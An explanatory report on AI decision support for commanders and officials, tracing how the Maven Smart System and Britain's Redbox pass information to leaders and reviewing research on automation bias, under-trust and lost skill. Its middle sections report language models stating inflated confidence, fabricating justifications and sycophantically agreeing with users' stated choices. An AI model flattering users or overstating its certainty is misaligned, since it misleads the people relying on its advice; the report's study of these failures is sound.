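# AI decision support for senior officials and commanders, and the risk of over-trust

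## What AI decision support for leaders does, and what over-trust means

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests conclusions or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Military commanders have used such software for decades in weather models, campaign simulations and early-warning networks, but leaders' wish for such guidance is much older. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recall King Croesus, who destroyed his own empire after asking an oracle whether to attack Persia and hearing that he would destroy a great empire.

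Newer systems do far more. Computer-vision models identify vehicles and buildings in video. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, summarise reports and answer questions about them. Generals, ministers and chief executives usually see the results on an integrated dashboard, which combines data from many sources on one screen. Increasingly, they also use a co-pilot, a decision-support system they can question in ordinary language. The fear is that leaders will come to approve the systems' proposals without judging them. The opposite failure, which gets less attention, is that leaders can dismiss good advice because it came from a machine.

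Probasco and colleagues sort the military uses into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning and execution (choosing targets, matching weapons to them, drafting courses of action) and prediction (forecasting unrest, or a plan's chance of success). These uses deserve very different degrees of confidence. A model can use physics to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but it has no comparable laws for predicting whether a city will revolt, and few combat models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. Vendors sell products that span all three categories, so a commander who has good reason to trust the map may trust the forecast displayed beside it just as much.

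### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented military example began with Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to have software do the first review of drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more footage than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went entirely unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed and broadly favourable account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and later became the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of the analysts in a March 2026 demonstration, "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

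Google worked on Maven early on and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industrial partner. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the developers worked in short, repeated rounds of labelling data, building models and gathering users' reactions, whereas a normal defence project passes a finished stage from one organisation to the next. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets in images. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the Palantir-built platform on which people see and act on those models' output. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first used it in late 2020, in the Scarlet Dragon exercise series, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*.

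MSS spread because it saved people a lot of tedious work. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimates that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications, troop records and the state of supply chains, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Stanley says that MSS replaced "eight or nine systems", though by September he was saying "six, eight, ten", as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. MSS now also covers logistics, force readiness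 and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

MSS was already widely used when a memorandum of March 2026 ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. An official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September. Since 1 October, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to obtain accounts for their authorised staff. NATO has its own version of the system.

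The language model was a late addition to MSS. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects MSS to language models. The platform lets users query documents they upload, build assistants for particular jobs and ask about the battlefield in plain English. The arrangement broke down in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief was saying by September that the MSS work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude in early October.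 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and some open-weight models, and that people building applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The change matters for trust because what an officer learned about where one model tends to go wrong may not hold for the next, and the interface may look the same.

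### One item of information, from sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a truck with a folded mast, parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. The truck is invented, but the steps that follow are based on public accounts of MSS and similar systems, though real systems sometimes change their order.

The camera adds footage, with a known date, of a place where there are no friendly soldiers. It doesn't show what is outside the frame or under a roof, or what happened before or after the recording. Where aircraft can fly limits what they can film, and an enemy can place a decoy for them to see. CSET, Georgetown University's research centre on security and emerging technology, lists sensor availability and deception among the factors that skew military data.

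The software then merges the footage with other records of the same spot by placing them together on a map. These might include an intercepted radio signal, the positions of friendly units, or an entry in a site database that lists the warehouse as a military depot. The other records give the truck its meaning. But the sources come in formats that were not designed to fit together, and converting them loses detail. The most serious loss is of provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and who checked it. A depot entry from ten years ago and a video frame from this morning can appear as symbols of the same size. Designers can prevent that by keeping dates and sources attached to each item. CSIS describes at length what MSS merges but does not explain how, or whether, the display marks the age of a record. Outdated maps are the suspected cause of the US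 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

A computer-vision model then compares the truck's pixels with patterns from its training and produces a score for each possible category, say 0.7 for "radar vehicle" and 0.2 for "crane lorry". If the top score passes a threshold set by the operators, a yellow box appears around the truck. Software can now count, search for and track the truck as a radar vehicle, but the possibility that it is a crane lorry is no longer shown. A lower threshold would produce more false boxes and a higher one would miss more real radars, and no setting avoids both errors. The scores also depend on how closely the scene resembles the training images. For example, Probasco and colleagues say that a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston would not necessarily do well over Germany or Russia.

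An analyst checks the label on each box, and MSS makes that check quick. But a launcher that scored just below the threshold has no box, so nothing prompts anyone to look at it.

Once a person has accepted the detection, it moves into a workflow where software ranks both targets and the means of striking them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have them ranked by strategic importance. For a given target, MSS proposes aircraft or weapons and ranks them on time to strike, distance and fuel. Ranking gives an overloaded headquarters the priorities it lacks, but it leaves out whatever the formula has no term for, which might include the fact that the town's mayor is negotiating a surrender. It also leaves out the margins between options, so scores of 0.81 and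 0.80 produce the same ranking as scores of 0.81 and 0.30.

A language model can then turn the collected material into a paragraph, or answer a question about it. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US agency for satellite intelligence, says that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time, according to CSIS. No analyst could read that many. But hedges are easily lost when the material is condensed, so that "possible radar vehicle, one source" becomes "a radar vehicle near the depot". CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications, so a summary may also contain a sentence that no source supports. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into MSS and on to a language-model assistant, which then recommended next steps. Each model in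 such a chain treats the previous model's output as fact unless someone has built in a way to pass on the uncertainty.

The leader sees the truck only as an icon, a rank and two lines of text on a screen. The screen lets a commander compare the truck with everything else in the theatre and discuss the same picture with a distant headquarters. Users can switch kinds of data on and off, so the view also depends on what a member of staff chose to show that morning.

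The leader supplies the purpose of the campaign, the law, the political consequences and the appetite for risk, which the data lack. The order then goes out through the same interface, and sensors watch the result. Klare adds that damage reports feed into the next target list within minutes. This feedback corrects only some errors. A damage assessment can confirm that a bomb destroyed the warehouse, but it is much less likely to reveal that the supposed truck was a crane.

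Small faults along such a path can add up. If four steps are each right 95 times in 100, and their errors are independent, all four will be right about 81 times in 100. Merging sensor data can instead reduce errors, because a second sensor may contradict the first and expose a mistake. This is much of the reason for merging. Human staffs have always condensed information too, and a colonel's morning briefing leaves out most of what the colonel read. But the general may have known the colonel for ten years and can ask how sure he is.

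### The same path in a ministry

In the British government, the Cabinet Office's AI team built a civilian counterpart called Redbox, named after the red cases in which ministers receive their papers. Civil servants could upload documents, ask questions about them and request a summary or a draft briefing. In January 2025 the government presented Redbox as part of Humphrey, a package whose other tools sort responses to public consultations, search past parliamentary debates and take minutes of meetings.

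Suppose a minister must decide whether to change a housing subsidy. Officials upload forty documents to an AI tool, which won't consider any study they leave out. Such tools commonly split documents into passages and give the language model only those that most resemble the question, so a caveat worded differently may never reach the model. The model writes two pages, which a policy official edits and the minister's private office shortens before the minister reads them. The tool has let officials draw on all forty documents, which none of them could have read by the evening, but the final briefing shows less of the disagreement among the sources. Consultation tools assign thousands of free-text answers to themes, which is similar to the detection step in MSS, and an answer that fits no theme is easily lost.

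Company dashboards are a clear example of the merging problem. They show sales, stock and cash on one page, and the chief executive may not know that two of the underlying databases define "customer" differently.

Ministers usually have more time and opportunity than commanders to correct a bad decision before it affects anyone. A minister's decision normally goes through lawyers, the finance ministry and perhaps parliament first, while a military strike may follow approval within minutes.

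### The case for these systems

Proponents of AI decision support point out that, without it, commanders must combine shifting, incomplete and partly false information about their own forces, the enemy, weather, terrain and politics. More sensors have made this worse. In *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026), officials describe the Marine Corps as "data-rich but information-poor", a problem that a new AI reporting tool in the Maven Smart System (MSS) is meant to fix.

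Advocates of AI decision support mention speed most often. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, said that the tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Japan's defence plan sets faster decision-making through AI as a target for 2027. Another benefit is a shared picture of events. Palantir says in its documentation that everyone gets a live, synchronised view, so a logistics officer and a targeting officer can work from the same map. The tools can also help staff consider more options. A staff short of time may work up only two plans properly, whereas software can compare every aircraft in range and let the user test plans against each other before anyone commits to one.

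CSIS goes further and holds that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports the claim about speed with figures on output and staffing, but it offers no measurement of rigor or judgment quality and does not show what people do with the time they save. If the share of an analyst's time spent gathering information fell from 97 percent to 50, the analyst could use the freed hours to think harder about each case or to handle many more cases at the same depth or less, and either would count as a success in speed.

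Some officials hope for more than the technology can deliver. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement expressing hope for "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They respond that a thousand tosses of a coin can establish that it is fair but can't help predict the next toss. An enemy's next move is uncertain in the same way, and no amount of data can remove that uncertainty.

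Supporters also object to the popular idea that the machine is in charge. "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets," Sankar said, and he denied that this happens. His denial is consistent with public accounts of who gives approval, in which a person makes the selection and gives the order. It leaves open how much that approval is worth when software has already found, labelled and ranked the options. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished a platform for awareness and information-sharing from one for command and control, and thought that the new status of MSS could move it towards command and control.

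### How a senior user differs from an analyst

Most of what follows depends on who is using the system. An analyst who doubts the yellow box can reopen the video, compare it with yesterday's and ask a colleague. After seeing hundreds of these boxes, the analyst also learns that the model confuses cranes with radars at dusk. A general sees the icon late in the process, along with forty other matters, and rarely sees enough cases of any one type to learn the model's pattern of errors.

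Seniority has advantages too. The general may know that a neighbouring command has people in that town, or that the government has promised to spare it, and so can reject a recommendation that looked faultless to everyone of lower rank. Leaders can also order a delay, which an analyst usually cannot. They are responsible for the outcome whatever the software recommended, and may have to answer for it to a court or parliament.

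Leaders also tend to receive AI output second-hand. One US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, told Vincent of a rule for subordinates: if a product has not been through AI at least once, "you don't get to come into my office". The rule was meant to make people practise, but it also means that whoever sits in that office now reads only work that a model has touched, presented under a human signature. A leader can thus over-trust a system without ever logging in to it. Agreement among the staff also loses some of its value, because if the intelligence, operations and legal sections all worked from the same summary, their three concurring opinions may be worth little more than one.

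### What counts as trusting too much

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An officer may distrust a system and follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the user fails to act or check because the system raised no alert, as when it never draws a box around a launcher in an image. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

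When a system does give advice, the advice is correct or wrong, and the user follows or rejects it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Justified reliance | Under-trust: the user loses the benefit of good advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-trust: commission error | Justified rejection |

Over-trust means accepting wrong advice and under-trust means rejecting correct advice, and reducing one can easily increase the other. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor measure of how well they judge it. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. One commander accepts the 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones, making no errors. A second also accepts 80 but cannot tell good advice from bad, and so accepts about 16 wrong recommendations and rejects about 16 correct ones,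 making about 32 errors. A third accepts all 100 and makes 20 errors, fewer than the commander who rejects advice indiscriminately.

The two kinds of error seldom do equal harm, however. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is correct, *W* the harm from following a wrong one and *R* the harm from rejecting a correct one. A user with no other information should follow the advice only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, *p* need only exceed 50 percent. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. A user should therefore follow a system that is right 80 percent of the time when it routes supply trucks, but not when it nominates buildings to strike. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. It requires someone to know how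 reliable the system is on each task and to tell the user.

The table covers only cases where the system gives advice, so it leaves out omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A single good result also doesn't show whether the user thought about the advice, because a commander who studies a correct recommendation before approving it is counted in the same cell as one who approves it unread.

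"Human in the loop", the phrase officials use most often to reassure the public, means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Both of those commanders meet that requirement. Effective judgement also requires that the user understand the case well enough to reject a wrong recommendation, and have the time and authority to do so. The difference between the two commanders shows only when the advice is wrong. An experimenter can insert a bad recommendation and observe the response, but a headquarters at war usually learns that it received one only afterwards, if at all.

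## Reasons to expect deference, and reasons to doubt it

Bad advice in wartime usually comes to light late or never, so much of the worry about deferential leaders rests on theories of why a capable and conscientious person might stop judging what a machine proposes. Psychologists have tested some of these theories, mostly on students, pilots and doctors. Officers and scholars have argued for others, which may well be right but have little measurement to support them.

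### Checking costs more than accepting

The simplest explanation for deference is that accepting a recommendation takes a second, while checking it means finding the original video, reading the report behind the summary or phoning someone. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is wrong one time in 20 and that spending an hour checking each recommendation catches half of the errors. The user then spends 40 hours for every error caught. If engineers improve the system until it is wrong one time in 100, that rises to 200 hours. Each check is worth less as the system improves, so a user who checks less may be responding sensibly. Spending 200 hours to avoid bombing a school would still be worthwhile, but the officer who saves that time is not the person who would suffer the harm.

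Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, searched for experiments from 1983 to 2015 in which automation had led people into error. They kept 40 of 890 papers, including six on health care, and rated how hard it was to verify the machine's output in each task. They found automation bias even in single tasks, although specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, had mostly held that it appears only when people do several tasks at once. The single tasks where it appeared typically required the person to diagnose something and made checking difficult. A general's task in reading a ranked list of targets is closer to these than to reading a dial.

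Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the evidence is weaker than their number might suggest. One direct test also did not show the expected pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software did not flag and acted on alerts that were wrong, but they made no more of these mistakes when the task was complex or when the researchers interrupted them. Participants may have been unwilling to make even an easy check, or the difficulty of checking may matter less than the theory implies.

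### Reliable systems dull attention

If a system almost always raises the alarm when something is wrong, its users may stop looking for themselves. The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of it. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

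Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge was on the same screen.

Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the gap should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits, and the abstract of the published paper reports that the unaided students outperformed those with the aid. They did so on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.7 against 83.7. By Skitka's averages, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about six fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times the harm of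 a routine mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The students with the aid underestimated it, putting its accuracy at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. They still relied on it, so teaching leaders to be sceptical of AI in general might change their stated opinion of a system more than their use of it.

In later studies, Skitka tested whether people who follow bad advice dismiss contrary evidence or never look for it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied between them. On average, students favoured neither source and mostly followed whichever was stated to be more reliable. A similar study about a car gave the same result. Some individuals consistently favoured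 the computer and others the gauges, but Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they act before checking anything else.

The participants were students earning course credit, and they could always find the correct answer by glancing at simulator gauges that never erred. A commander who doubts a target label can only compare it with other fallible sources. That could make over-reliance worse, because checking is less conclusive, or it could make people warier.

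Leaders also have to answer for their decisions, which ought to keep them alert, but evidence from pilots is mixed. On airline-style flight decks, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, but this emerged only from a later look at the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared, so an officer who sincerely recalls checking a target may be mistaken.

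### Three panels and one old record

If people mostly weigh contrary evidence sensibly when they see it, a screen that hides such evidence does more damage than one that contains a mistake. Merging data can hide it by removing the record of where each piece came from. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that a system's design can contain political and ethical choices that the commander using it never sees. One such choice is the threshold for labelling a building "military", and the officer looking at the map may not know that someone set it.

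When the record of where information came from is lost, one piece of evidence can also look like several. Suppose that 10 percent of the buildings in a district are military, so an officer with no evidence about a particular building should put the odds that it is military at 1 to 9. Three panels on the dashboard then mark it as military: a site list, a label on the satellite image and a sentence in a written summary. If each mark is five times as likely to appear on a military building as on a civilian one, its likelihood ratio is five, and the officer should update the odds by multiplying them by that number.

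If the three marks come from independent sources, the odds become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 to 9, or 125 to 9, and the chance that the building is military is 125/134, about 93 percent. If all three panels copied one old record, there is only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 5 to 9 and the chance is 5/14, about 36 percent. With two independent sources and one copy, the chance is about 74 percent.

| What lies behind the three panels | Odds | Chance that the building is military |
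|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Two independent sources and one copy | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| One record, copied twice | 5 to 9 | 36% |

If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, the officer should strike only if the probability that the building is a legitimate target is above about 91 percent. The probability in the first row passes that test, while in the last row the building is more likely than not civilian, yet the dashboard can look the same in both cases. Copies of a record also always agree, so a user who takes agreement between panels as a good sign will find the copied record especially convincing.

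Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for an organisation whose members all rely on similar AI systems and so lose the differences in outlook that would help them notice a surprise or a deception. If an intelligence officer drafts an assessment with a co-pilot, and the general then asks the same co-pilot whether the assessment is sound, the general has not had a second opinion. Putting the same question to the model many times and looking for agreement doesn't help much either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that this method, called repeated sampling, can confidently reproduce a shared error.

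Even adding a second person may help less than one would hope. In Skitka's flight simulator, 48 pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. The second member of each pair was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the result concerns a busy colleague, not a dedicated reviewer.

But advisers are seldom completely dependent on one another. A lawyer who works from the same summary as the planners will ask different questions about it, such as what stands next to the target. People can also mistake one source for several without a computer. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all of the intelligence behind the claim came from one informant, code-named Curveball,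 who had made it up. Software that kept a proper record of sources could have shown how much of the reporting came from one man.

### Groupthink and lost skill

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress its doubts for the sake of agreement. Irving Janis, the psychologist who popularised the term in 1972, applied it to President Kennedy's advisers before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. A machine's recommendation could make groupthink worse. An adviser who objects has to dispute the recommendation as well as the leader, and usually can't explain how it was produced. If the recommendation arrives before the discussion, it may also determine what the group discusses. On the other hand, a leader can ask a computer, which has no career to protect, for the best case against a plan when no one in the room wants to make it. Which effect is stronger probably depends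 on whether the leader asks for that case.

Over time, deference could become hard to reverse. People who no longer practise a judgement may lose the ability to make it, and then they can't tell when the machine is wrong. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make this argument about moral judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They take from Aristotle the idea that practical wisdom is a habit people form by deliberating about particular cases. An officer who repeatedly defers forms a different habit, even if the machine is more accurate than the officer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar case about what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the trained ability to grasp a confused situation quickly.

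The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had begun routinely using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced. But this was a single before-and-after comparison, and Sánchez notes that such designs can't rule out other causes, which might include a change in patients or workload.

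The medical figure is weak evidence of how quickly, or whether, a general's judgement would fade, because spotting growths is a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, while few officers often practise commanding a campaign under any system. If Ringquist and Thompson are right, today's generals are also the wrong people to study, because they formed their judgement before these tools existed. The damage would appear in officers who are now captains. Ringquist and Thompson do not argue for refusing the tools, and they point out that someone who routinely ignores help that would improve decisions may lack prudence.

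### A fluent and agreeable adviser

A co-pilot is also worrying because its guesses can read as smoothly as facts, and its answers tend to match the views of the person asking.

When well-calibrated speakers say they are 70 percent sure, they are right about 70 percent of the time. Language models often fall well short of this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four rival answers to a question. The four figures should add up to 100 percent. Depending on how confidence was measured, the average total ran from about 198 to 315 percent when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from about 135 to 243 percent when they were presented as the user's.

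Small models are even more overconfident on a hard exam. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that were right between 16 and 29 percent of the time stated a confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components inside models, which responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Training a raw model to be a helpful assistant may make it more overconfident.

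*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that models can give a useful indication of how sure they are without special training. But rewording the request without changing its meaning changed the scores enough to alter decisions that depended on a threshold. If a headquarters had people review only the answers on which the model reported less than 80 percent confidence, rewording the prompt could change which answers they reviewed. All of these studies concern what models write. Commanders have long experience of briefers who sound surer than they should, and some may discount a model's stated confidence too.

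Researchers call the second tendency sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI systems giving interpersonal advice approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warm and empathetic are more sycophantic. The danger for leaders differs from ordinary automation bias because they over-trust their own judgement after a seemingly independent adviser has endorsed it.

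How the leader asks makes a large difference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, ranging from what to call a cat to which job offer to take. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When the user announced a settled choice and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement was 24 points higher on average than with a neutral question, and it was higher in 105 of the 106 models.

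Many newer models resist a user who seeks agreement by ending a sentence with "right?". Claude Fable 5, for instance, agreed 32 points less often than when asked a neutral question. But every model that significantly resisted "right?" agreed at least as often when the user stated a settled choice as when the user asked a neutral question, so Parikh doubts that the resistance reflects good judgement. Commanders often announce what they intend and then invite comment, which is close to the wording that drew agreement from almost every model. However, the test allowed only yes or no answers, and agreeing with one of two reasonable options is not an error.

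It is less clear that sycophancy leads to worse decisions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves as more intelligent. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that such studies often don't compare a typical model with no AI, and that they measure attitudes when the worry is about choices. Their own experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting share prices and giving money away. Participants said which way they were leaning, some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and all made a final choice.

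The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. A version prompted to flatter more brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 percent expected AI advice to drive people apart.

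Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, allow for it, and take the information that remains. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. These results are reassuring about flattery, but the evidence on deference is more mixed. After talking to the model, participants changed their choices and became more confident in them, but their accuracy on questions with correct answers improved only slightly. The participants also weren't generals defending their own plans. Without an AI co-pilot, a general would usually rely on staff whose careers the general can affect, and who have their own reasons to agree.

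### Why leaders might not defer, and when they should

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticizes the assumption, now close to conventional wisdom among legal and ethical scholars, that commanders will rubber-stamp whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky cites research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in a decision to bomb something. In an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues, participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a machine than on information from an intelligence officer.

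Medicine offers an example of how under-trust can reduce accuracy. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92. The doctors either left much of the model's sound advice unused or didn't know how to get it. On narrower tasks, people and machines have worked together well. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

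Critics of AI advice also need to compare it with what leaders do without it. Kennedy's advisers in 1961 and Powell in 2003 made their mistakes without AI. Human judgement under pressure is often poor, and a tool that made bad decisions somewhat rarer could be worth having even if it introduced some new errors.

It is sometimes right to leave the machine alone. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches closely and remains responsible. Kahn adds that placing a person in front of a machine can increase the load on someone already under stress.

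A catapult launch, however, is an unusually favourable case. The Navy has performed it many times, the physics doesn't change, and nobody on the carrier is trying to deceive the computer. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that AI succeeds in commerce because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems and stable rules. Wars are rare, confused and lawless by comparison. A good record in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to how far a commander should defer in combat.

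When a system's reliability is known, a short calculation can show whether a user's interventions help. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100. Its user corrects half of the five errors, which adds 2.5 correct answers, but also wrongly overrides a tenth of the 95 correct answers, which removes 9.5. The final score is 95 + 2.5 − 9.5, or 88, which is lower than the 95 the system would have scored without supervision.

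More generally, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects and *o* the share of its correct answers that the user wrongly overrides. The user improves the result only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *oa*. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a user who corrects half of its errors improves the result only by overriding fewer than about one in 38 of its correct answers. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the user in the example raises accuracy from 80 to 82 percent.

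A low override rate does not by itself prove over-trust. Officers in a headquarters may almost never override the software because they have stopped thinking for themselves, or because the system is good and they know it.

The example counts all mistakes equally, and changing that can reverse the result. Suppose again that a wrongful strike does ten times the harm of a missed opportunity, and that all of the system's recommendations are to strike. Accepting all 100 leads to five wrongful strikes, or 50 units of harm. The user who intervenes allows 2.5 wrongful strikes and misses 9.5 good opportunities, for a total of 34.5 units. This user does less harm despite an accuracy of only 88 percent. Intervening is the better choice whenever a wrongful strike is more than 3.8 times as bad as a missed opportunity.

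### Speed and volume can erode restraint

Shereshevsky and another Israeli legal scholar, Yuval Shany, argue that AI targeting could greatly increase the destructiveness of war even if leaders judge individual recommendations well. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but it does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of mercy or for practical reasons, and sometimes because they couldn't find them or lacked the means to strike them.

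Decision-support systems weaken the last of these limits. Shereshevsky contrasts a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 in a day, a rate of more than 18,000 a year. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but commanders have wide discretion in applying that rule. Suppose a commander expects each strike to kill two civilians and reasonably judges that this is not excessive. A hundred such strikes would kill 200 civilians, and 18,000 would kill 36,000. This could happen even if every approval were careful, well informed and lawful, and no one trusted the system too much, so measures of automation bias would not detect a problem.

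Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, not a finding. Air campaigns are limited by aircraft, crews and bombs as well as by the ability to find targets, and a commander with 18,000 possible targets could use the longer list to choose those that endanger the fewest civilians. The argument is strongest where hostility is deep and an army already wants to hit as much as it can. But in such wars an army might cause enormous destruction without any AI, and Shereshevsky considers it an open question how much difference the absence of these systems would make.

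## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Four recent studies have tested how people use machine advice in military tasks, three of them with soldiers or future officers. Participants mostly did not defer to the machine, and American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of about the same age. Some of the evidence that people reject good advice is weaker than it first appears.

### Friend or enemy

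In the largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Sweden, Japan, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

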